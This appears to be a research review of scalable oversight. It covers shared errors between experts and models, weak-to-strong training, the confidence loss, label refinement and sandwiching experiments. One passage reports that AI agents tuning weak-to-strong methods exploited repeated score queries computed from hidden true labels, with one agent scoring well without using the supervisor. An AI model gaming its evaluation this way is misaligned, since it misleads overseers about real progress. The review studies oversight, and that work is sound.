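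*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar failures in people and 46 open-weight models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word in a problem could make it much easier or harder for both. These problems require no special training, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Textbooks often warn against mistakes that students make and experts have learned to avoid, but an expert's misconception is more likely to appear in a textbook as fact.

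### Comparisons with experts

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians, who ranged from doctors in specialist training to senior doctors, had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. For the model with the fewest misses, the published rates imply roughly the following pattern:

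| | Actual | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both list the correct diagnosis | 41% | 34% |
| Only the model does | 25% | 32% |
| Only the physician does | 10% | 17% |
| Neither does | 24% | 17% |

The model and the physician missed the same case about 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. But when both put a wrong diagnosis first, they named the same one less often than two models did. This is why Zöller and colleagues could improve accuracy by combining physicians' diagnoses with models' diagnoses, because support added up for correct diagnoses but was spread across different wrong ones. The benefit would be smaller if physicians and models only marked a proposed diagnosis as correct or incorrect, because two wrong judgments of the same diagnosis always match.

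An experiment with neuroscientists comes closer to a superhuman task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 experts two versions of a recent study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63% of the time, while language models averaged 81%. The answer key came from the published results, so it did not depend on the experts' ability to predict them.

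Different items were difficult for the models and the experts. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts and 0.75 between two models. On a task like this, a weak model's labels would repeat relatively few of the experts' mistakes, and gold loss correction could recover many of the true answers. But Luo and colleagues measured difficulty for people by the share of experts who answered correctly, and for models by how much more surprising the altered abstract was than the real one. This difference probably lowers the correlation between models and experts. Experts predicting unfamiliar results may also have been guessing much of the time. Guesses produce random errors, so the low correlation doesn't show that models avoid the false beliefs that experts hold.

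In breast screening, biopsies can confirm cancers that radiologists missed, which makes it possible to test whether AI models miss the same ones. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 women with confirmed cancer whose earlier scans two radiologists had reported as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier scans and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible but missed. Two image-recognition models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that counted as properly detected by screening, so they failed about 1.6 times as often on the missed cancers. The labels for the models' final training came from biopsy results, so that training did not reward copying the radiologists' opinions.

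*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either an AI system or human readers had missed, but not both. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for cancers the human readers missed. This suggests the two have different weaknesses. Because the study left out cancers that both missed, it cannot show how many weaknesses they share.

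The experts and the models worked separately in all of these comparisons, but their mistakes can become more alike if one sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all the same diagnoses as the clinician 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. In another trial, physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. If a company wants its chemists' labels to reveal the small model's mistakes, the chemists should mark the answers before they see the model's marks.

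### When nobody knows the answers

Researchers can't count shared mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. For the similarity measure by Goel and colleagues, they can calculate $c_{\text{obs}}$ from the answers alone, but they need the models' accuracy to calculate $c_{\text{exp}}$. The two chemists described earlier agreed on 92% of items. Their $\kappa_p$ is 0.75 if each is right on 80% of items, but 0 if each is right on 95.8%.

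An answer key written by experts can still miss mistakes that experts and models share. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the doctors who submitted the cases supplied the diagnoses used as the key, and a panel of medical professionals checked them. A false belief common among doctors would probably be in the key too, so a physician and a model that both repeated it would be marked right. Faulty keys can therefore hide the overlap in errors between models and experts, even though they exaggerate the overlap between models by marking them wrong when they correctly disagree with the key.

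Even when its answers are all correct, a small trusted set provides little evidence about how often experts and models err on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of 1,000 medical cases in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is about twice the expected rate, but it consists of only 15 cases. If a hospital wanted to be confident that the overlap was no more than 1.2 times the expected rate, a clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

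Researchers can therefore estimate how many mistakes experts and models share on superhuman tasks only by extrapolating from tasks with known answers. Where evidence is scarce, experts and models may share more mistakes because they rely on the same few publications. They may share fewer if the models learn from experiments or proof checkers, and so depend less on what people have written. Developers could extrapolate less far by recording experts' and models' answers to open questions before an experiment settles them, much as Luo and colleagues did with findings that were already published. But experts and models may not be wrong together as often on questions that an experiment can soon settle as on those that stay open, or they may be wrong together more often.

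## Which supervisor errors a stronger model copies

A mistake in the training labels harms a student model only if the student learns it. Researchers can measure how often students learn such mistakes with the weak-to-strong design that Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2023. The design uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor, so researchers can choose tasks that are too hard for the small model but whose answers they know.

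Their supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. With no further technique, the results differed sharply between tasks:

- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.
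- On chess puzzles, where the student had to name the best move, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students of very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without any training on puzzles.
- In reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

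In reward modelling, the "ground truth", or gold label, was a human labeller's choice. A low PGR on that task could therefore mean that the student failed to learn what makes an answer good or that it failed to learn the labellers' habits, and the experiment does not show which. The language and chess results are easier to interpret because most of those answers don't depend on a rater's taste.

### Equal error rates, different errors

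How much a student gains depends heavily on the pattern of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed this first in a simplified experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations as a list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first part of each list, and the student was one that could use more of it. By ignoring the extra numbers, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, including the wrong ones.

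They trained the supervisors on 10,000 items and the students on 13,000 more, with three versions of the labels:

1. The students learned from the supervisors' actual labels. They scored little better than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors substantially more often than the supervisors were right.
2. The researchers replaced those labels with the true ones and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. The students then scored far above the accuracy of their labels.
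3. The researchers took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and added random errors. The student scored about as well as that supervisor had before the random errors.

The third version most resembles a panel of experts, whose labels reflect both slips and false beliefs. The student filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of inherited error predicts for mistakes that a student can represent.

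Burns and colleagues then returned to ordinary fine-tuning on the language tasks and made six sets of labels for each one. All six had the same accuracy, but the errors fell on different items:

| Set of labels | Items with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that the small model got wrong |
| Random | Chosen at random |
| Longest prompt | The longest items |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest items |
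| Strong model unsure | Those on which a large model trained on ground truth was least confident |
| Strong model sure | Those on which that large model was most confidently right |

The PGR varied widely among the six, and the course of training differed too. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout, because they learned the task but could not learn the errors. With a real weak supervisor, they often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up its mistakes. With errors on the longest items, they picked up the mistakes much sooner.

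Errors on the longest items are probably the closest of the six to a false belief that experts share, because a simple rule predicts where the labels are wrong. If the labels are wrong on the longest 30% of items, a student can match every label by giving the true answer to the shorter items and the false answer to the longer ones. Its accuracy is then 70%, the same as its supervisor's, and its PGR is 0. A model can recognise a question about the chemists' misunderstood reaction about as easily as a long question.

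Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to find error patterns from which student models generalise well, such as random noise. The pattern that matters is the one in human errors, which their synthetic labels do not reveal.

### Copying during training

Given unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of 0. In practice, students train briefly on limited data, so the gain from weak-to-strong training depends partly on stopping before the student fully imitates the supervisor.

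Burns and colleagues measured the effect of training too long by checking the students against the true answers throughout. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's labels rather than memorising individual examples, since no item had yet come up twice.

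On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment according to ground truth gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. In reward modelling, the gain was about 0.05. A developer without ground truth cannot find that moment, but can stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels. On the language tasks, this left the PGR about 0.10 below the best achievable, so it recovered only about a third of the gain from ideal stopping.

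Agreement between students and supervisors is a second sign of copying. On all three kinds of task, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 85%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and received the same training. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This result is encouraging because a growing gap between student and supervisor does not automatically make copying worse.

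Student models that repeated errors in their answers also seemed to have learned more than those answers showed. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on a large model's internal activations, and these classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, classifiers trained the same way averaged 78%, well above the accuracy of the model's own answers and close to the 82% achieved by fine-tuning on ground truth. Training on flawed labels had therefore made correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, although extracting them still required true labels.

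### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed the training objective so that a student gets credit for trusting its own judgement. For a task with two labels, they minimise

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x), f_w(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\bigr),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to the first label, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The first term rewards agreement with the supervisor and the second rewards confidence. Together they are equivalent to training the student towards the single target

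$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x).$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ was 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a false answer a probability of 0.9. If the student leans towards the true answer, its target probability for the false answer is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and training strengthens its disagreement with the supervisor. If it leans towards the false answer, the target is 0.975, and training makes it surer of the mistake than the supervisor was.

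To make this workable, the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task before it trains on its own predictions. The rounding cut-off also adjusts so that half the predictions in each batch round up. This suits datasets with equal numbers of the two labels and presumably keeps the student from giving every item the same answer. Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only for tasks with a few possible labels.

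With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. The improvement came mainly from the student copying the supervisor less. When the size gap was large, stopping training at the ideal point, rather than the point chosen using weak labels, raised PGR by about 0.15 for ordinary students but only about 0.05 for students trained with the confidence loss. In a few cases the students matched the true labels better than the weak labels they had trained on. A simpler method, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

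The confidence loss works to the extent that the student's initial prediction is better than its supervisor's label. That was likely when a tiny model supervised a large one, but it is less likely when the student learned chemistry from the same textbooks as the expert panel supervising it. The loss would then reinforce any mistakes the student and the panel already share.

### When the supervisor is easy to predict

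The student models in these experiments had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but never to imitate small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that copying supervisor errors may be a much bigger problem when people are the supervisors, and that their results may be too optimistic.

They tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's verdict on the item to every prompt, so the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly just by reading the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped considerably on several tasks. A real student wouldn't see the expert's verdict in the prompt, but one that can work out what an expert would say has much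 the same information. This experiment shows that size alone does not stop a student with that information from imitating its supervisor.

A second difference could also inflate the results. Some of the language tasks probably resemble material in the pretraining data, such as science questions that people had answered on web forums, so the students may have already learned most of what they needed. To reduce this advantage, Burns and colleagues tested image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, a much older image classifier, supervised them with labels that were 56.6% accurate. The better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Students can therefore outperform a supervisor on a task even when their pretraining included no labels for it. The experiment didn't test how well they could predict human mistakes.

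### A dispute over copied errors

Readers of these results have drawn opposite conclusions about Yudkowsky's claim that a system trained on human feedback will learn the raters' predictable errors. One side holds that the experiments already confirm it. Their case rests on rough readings from the published graphs of the language tasks. Take a supervisor that is right on 60% of items:

- Where the supervisor is right, the student agrees with it about 90% of the time, so it makes mistakes of its own on 6% of all items.
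- Where the supervisor is wrong, the student repeats the wrong answer about 70% of the time, which is 28% of all items.

The student is therefore wrong on 34% of items, and both student and supervisor are wrong on 28% of all items. On this reading, errors learned from the supervisor are already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

The other side objects that a student can share its supervisor's error without having copied it. These tasks have only two labels, so when the student and supervisor both get an item wrong, they must give the same wrong answer. Some of this overlap would occur on hard items even if the student had trained on perfect labels.

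The ceiling, the accuracy of models fine-tuned on ground truth, helps to separate the two. It averaged 82% on a subset of the language tasks, an error rate of 18%. If that figure applies here, the implied PGR is 0.27, close to the 0.25 that Burns and colleagues report for ordinary training across the largest gap. The weak labels would then account for about 16 of the student's 34 points of error, and the rest would have occurred anyway. That share, roughly half, is smaller than the first side claims but still large. The SciQ experiment suggests that random label errors at the same rate would have caused far fewer student errors.

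The more optimistic readers also stress that students nearly always beat their supervisors, that larger students copy them less, and that early stopping should keep a student from getting worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for early stopping. It derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. The bounds also imply that the supervisor should be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. Experts who share a false belief are confidently wrong, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the data shift.

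Early stopping has limits as a defence. A developer without ground truth would have to find the stopping point on similar tasks with known answers and hope that it carried over. Even then, stopping only preserves the student's gains so far, and if models learn to predict their supervisors quickly, the stopping point will come early and performance will level off. Larger students will keep doing better only if their grasp of the task improves faster with size than their ability to predict the supervisor, as it did in the OpenAI experiments. Human supervisors could reverse that, for the reason Burns and colleagues give.

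Both sides also cite an experiment that trained image classifiers on labels skewed towards similar-looking classes. Accuracy held up fairly well while the true label remained the most common one for each image, but dropped from nearly 90% to about 50% once a wrong label was equally common. One side takes this as proof that networks tolerate systematic errors. The other replies that the errors that matter are those most labellers make, which the experiment did not test. The reply is the stronger argument, because a network of any size that learns the most common label will avoid errors made by a minority of labellers but copy those made by most of them.

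### Outplaying the players in the data

A model trained on chess games can, under some conditions, play better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models had no information about ratings or the quality of moves. The first two still played at a rating of around 1500, far above anyone in the first model's data. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

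A model that perfectly imitates $k$ players learns their average,

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. If the model picks its moves with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, and so cannot exceed the best player's. The models gained their advantage from low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time. This amounts to a majority vote among the players.

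Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% blunder. If the blunders are spread over six different moves, 10% each, the best move is the most common one, and the model always plays it at low temperature. If all 60% make the same blunder, the model always makes it too, and plays the position worse than the average player does. Low-temperature sampling helped mostly in a small number of positions. It raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

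Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions common enough to compare, the moves varied less than those in the weaker players' games. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. This explanation fits the distinction between random and systematic error, but three models are too few to establish it. The comparison also leaves out most middle-game positions, because they occur only once. The researchers say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

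*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) controlled the errors directly by giving simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about fictional people and places, then training GPT-2 on what they wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the experts' errors were independent and spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common one. If a question had only two possible labels, all the errors would fall on the same wrong label, and the majority of such experts would almost always be wrong.

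Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote cannot always be relied on. They tested another way for a model to do better, in which experts write mainly about what they know. Each expert now knew as little as 1% or 10% of the facts. Given enough experts and a strong enough tendency to stick to their own subjects, the model still became highly accurate. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is that

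$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\bigr] > 0,$$

where $r$ is how well an expert answers item $x$ and $g$ is the probability that the answer in the data came from that expert. In words, whoever knows more about an item must tend to be the one who labels it.

This suggests that a company could improve a trusted set by sending each question to chemists who work on that type of reaction instead of dividing the questions at random. This would help with mistakes that are common among chemists but that specialists avoid, though not with mistakes that specialists also make. The third possibility that Abreu and colleagues consider is a model that combines facts from different experts to answer questions none of them could. They gave the experts in that experiment no false beliefs, so it does not show how well such combinations survive systematic errors.

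### Errors made by people

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used real human mistakes. They hired online workers to answer 1,000 everyday requests, told them to spend only one or two minutes on each, and trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the answers. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, and described a forest that does not appear on maps. The trained model gave the correct explanation because it had learned the term's meaning in pretraining.

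Workers preferred the model's answers to their colleagues' with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of requests. This supports the idea that students can outperform human supervisors as well as small-model supervisors. In parallel experiments, small models supervised students on school mathematics, database code and safe responses to requests. These students also outperformed their supervisors, but they learned some of their supervisors' errors and fell well short of models trained on correct answers.

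Developers usually follow this first stage of training with a second, in which people compare pairs of the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ye and colleagues found that one common method, direct preference optimisation, helped little or not at all when small models supplied both the answers and the comparisons, though it worked when the comparisons were always correct. The method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the student learned to exploit mistakes in the small models' comparisons, and with a strong one, it could not change enough to unlearn the errors from the first stage.

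Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the training data:

1. Split the dataset in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between the old and new answers, and replace a limited share of the old ones where the new one wins.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

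This method did better than preference optimisation, both when small models were the supervisors and when the hurried workers were. Replacing answers without asking the supervisor made the models worse, so even unreliable judgements helped.

The dataset improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The workers met that condition, since they could recognise a good explanation of a random forest after a colleague had failed to write one. The condition fails on items where the supervisors share a false belief. On those items they would reject the model's true answers and accept false ones, and each round would bring the data closer to the false belief. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion. Having the strong model correct the weak labels reduces their bias, but some of the error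 can remain where the weak labels point firmly to the wrong concept.

The human study therefore provides more evidence about errors caused by haste than about errors caused by limited ability. Ye and colleagues state that the workers were capable of doing the task, and that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make on problems that are too hard for them. They suggest competition mathematics as a closer test. GPT-4o graded the results, so the scores could also include mistakes that it shares with the student.

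### Searching for methods that copy less

The most successful attempt to improve PGR so far used AI agents to do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 train a 4-billion-parameter model under the supervision of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

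Like the confidence loss, several of the agents' methods weigh the supervisor's labels against the strong model's predictions. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of item and combines that estimate with the strong model's prediction before any training. This method is similar to a confusion matrix, but its error rates can differ between items, and it uses the strong model's predictions instead of a trusted set. It could help with errors that the supervisor makes and the strong model does not.

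The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions and receive a PGR score computed from those labels. The true labels therefore influenced the choice of method, much as they influenced the ideal stopping point in the OpenAI experiments. Some agents exploited this. On mathematics problems, one found that the most frequent answer was often correct, so it could score well without using the supervisor. On a superhuman task, the score would have to be computed from gold labels, and their bias would affect which methods the agents chose.

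The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but not on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried the method with the PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's own preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels.

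## Sandwiching and what it assumes about experts

Small models can stand in for human supervisors, but they may not make the same mistakes as people. Sandwiching tests people directly. Non-experts work with a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts who took no part then supply the answer key. If the non-experts reach the experts' answers, their way of working with the model passes this test of oversight, but the test's reliability depends on how accurate the answer key is.

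### The layers of the sandwich

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into a research programme at Anthropic and ran a first experiment. In an example they borrow from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has learned more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or false. The participants may question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians judge the result at the end.

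The full design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use the result of that comparison to improve the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt without expert feedback, because nobody could judge a model that outperforms the best experts. The non-experts stand for future experts who supervise a model that knows more than they do, and the experts stand for the ground truth.

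### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of live experts. The tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they depended on the model to find the relevant passages.

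Five people worked on each of the two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. They answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that these exclusions could hide cases where the model's help makes no difference.

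| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the model scored higher than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts. Many described ways of catching its errors. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

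Bowman and colleagues do not think this method would be good enough for more capable models. Participants sometimes accepted plausible falsehoods, and their confidence was poorly calibrated. On the 84 MMLU questions where their weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them on a superhuman task.

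### Where the gain came from

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026) to find out how the participants had beaten the model. On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers, whereas they might have led to better ones if questioning had exposed the model's errors. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation were also less likely to be right.

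Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise took the model's word. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that participants knew a share $k$ of the MMLU answers and guessed among four options on the rest. Their unaided score gives

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \qquad k \approx 0.43.$$

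If they had kept those answers and otherwise accepted the model's reply to the simplest prompt, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people have partial knowledge and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. But the calculation shows that a gain of this size does not require anyone to catch the model in a mistake.

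The message counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a hard question can lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, even if the conversation helps. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants in that task, where they could check the model's claims against the text, reached 76.8%, higher than the 72% that the calculation above gives.

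The explanation matters because the strategy stops working as models improve. People who rely on it can improve on the model's answers only where they know the right answer and the model gets it wrong. Once the model correctly answers every question they can answer, they can do no better than accept its answers.

### Two further experiments

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that ordinary people would know little about. The two-answer questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They made a first guess, then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without access to the web. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers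 before the conversation.

People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, accuracy was 69% for people who had not seen the two arguments and 73% for those who had. The model alone scored 75%, significantly better than the people who had not seen the arguments. The arguments did help on questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

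In 72 cases, a participant got the answer right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had simply changed to the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. So some people caught errors by questioning the model, but not often enough to outperform it.

The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. They knew the model was usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its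 answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the list significantly reduced accuracy (72% compared with 74%). That difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who could earn a bonus for correct answers. The quality of the list partly explains these results, since experts who reviewed the research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 had got wrong judged only 39% of the questions likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

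Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something. But several wrote that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

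A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and scored 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that seeing the model's answer does harm, but it suggests that people who read that answer first lose much of the information they could get by comparing it with their own. If the mistakes of these ten people and GPT-4 were independent, they would disagree on 38.5% of questions, and where they agreed they would be right 89% of the time.

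Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help, on two-option questions, with non-experts, so these results do not show that oversight fails in general. They note that confirmation bias may be weaker where judges find it easier to evaluate the answers.

### Four assumptions

A successful sandwich is evidence about superhuman tasks only under further assumptions:

1. The experts' answer key is right.
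2. Non-experts err relative to experts in the way that experts err relative to the truth.
3. The model does not share the experts' errors.
4. A method that works below expert level also works above it.

### Is the key right?

In the first experiment, nobody had measured the top layer, expert performance on MMLU. The benchmark's creators had hypothesised the 90% figure for a committee of specialists. During their pilots, Bowman and colleagues also found recurring formatting errors in the questions and had to fix the most systematic ones before the experiment.

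Researchers did test experts on GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, and their reliability as the top layer turned out to be uncertain. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting items on which they later identified errors. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, which put it between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires.

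The 65% measures how often an expert chose the answer in a key that another expert had written. It could mean that the key is perfect and other experts are right 65% of the time. But suppose that the key and the other experts are equally accurate, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. Their accuracy $p$ then satisfies

$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3} = 0.65,$$

which makes both right on about 80% of questions. The adjusted figure of 74% gives about 86%. Someone who writes a question has obvious advantages over someone who sees it for the first time, so the key is probably better than this. The two percentages alone cannot show how much better.

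Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection removes many careless or idiosyncratic errors from the answer key, but not errors that come from a false belief shared by the question's writer and both checkers. Such a question could even qualify because non-experts found the true answer online and were marked wrong under the key.

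Researchers can check part of an answer key against experiments or proofs, as in the audits described earlier, but comparing experts' answers cannot expose a mistake they all make.

### Do non-experts err as experts do?

Non-experts in these experiments mostly lacked information and knew it, which gave them a reason to consult the model. Working alone, Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 54% confidence and 57% accuracy on MMLU, and 38% confidence and 49% accuracy on QuALITY. Chemists who all learned the same false account of a reaction would be highly confident in their wrong answer, and so would have a reason to overrule the model.

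The errors can also have different causes. Much of the difficulty on QuALITY came from the time limit, and a participant with another 20 minutes could have read the story. Experts working on a superhuman task have no comparable text that would give them the answer.

Researchers can partly test this assumption. They could collect questions that experts once got wrong and that later evidence settled, then compare the experts' confidence and patterns of error with those of non-experts on ordinary questions. They could also imitate the expert's position more closely by recruiting people who firmly hold a common misconception and giving them a model that answers correctly on that topic. They cannot compare the two groups on questions where experts' errors are still undetected.

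### Does the model share the experts' mistakes?

If the model makes the same mistakes as the experts and leads the non-experts to accept them, the team scores higher than it should. A medical test's score is inflated in the same way when the test repeats the mistakes of the reference it is compared with.

Sandwiching also tends to pair people with a model whose mistakes differ from theirs, because researchers choose a model with knowledge the participants lack. An expert may gain less from a model whose knowledge of the subject comes from the expert's own profession. In the study of written medical cases, physicians and models missed the same cases more often than chance would predict. Sandwiching experiments can therefore overstate how much a model will correct its supervisor when the supervisor is an expert.

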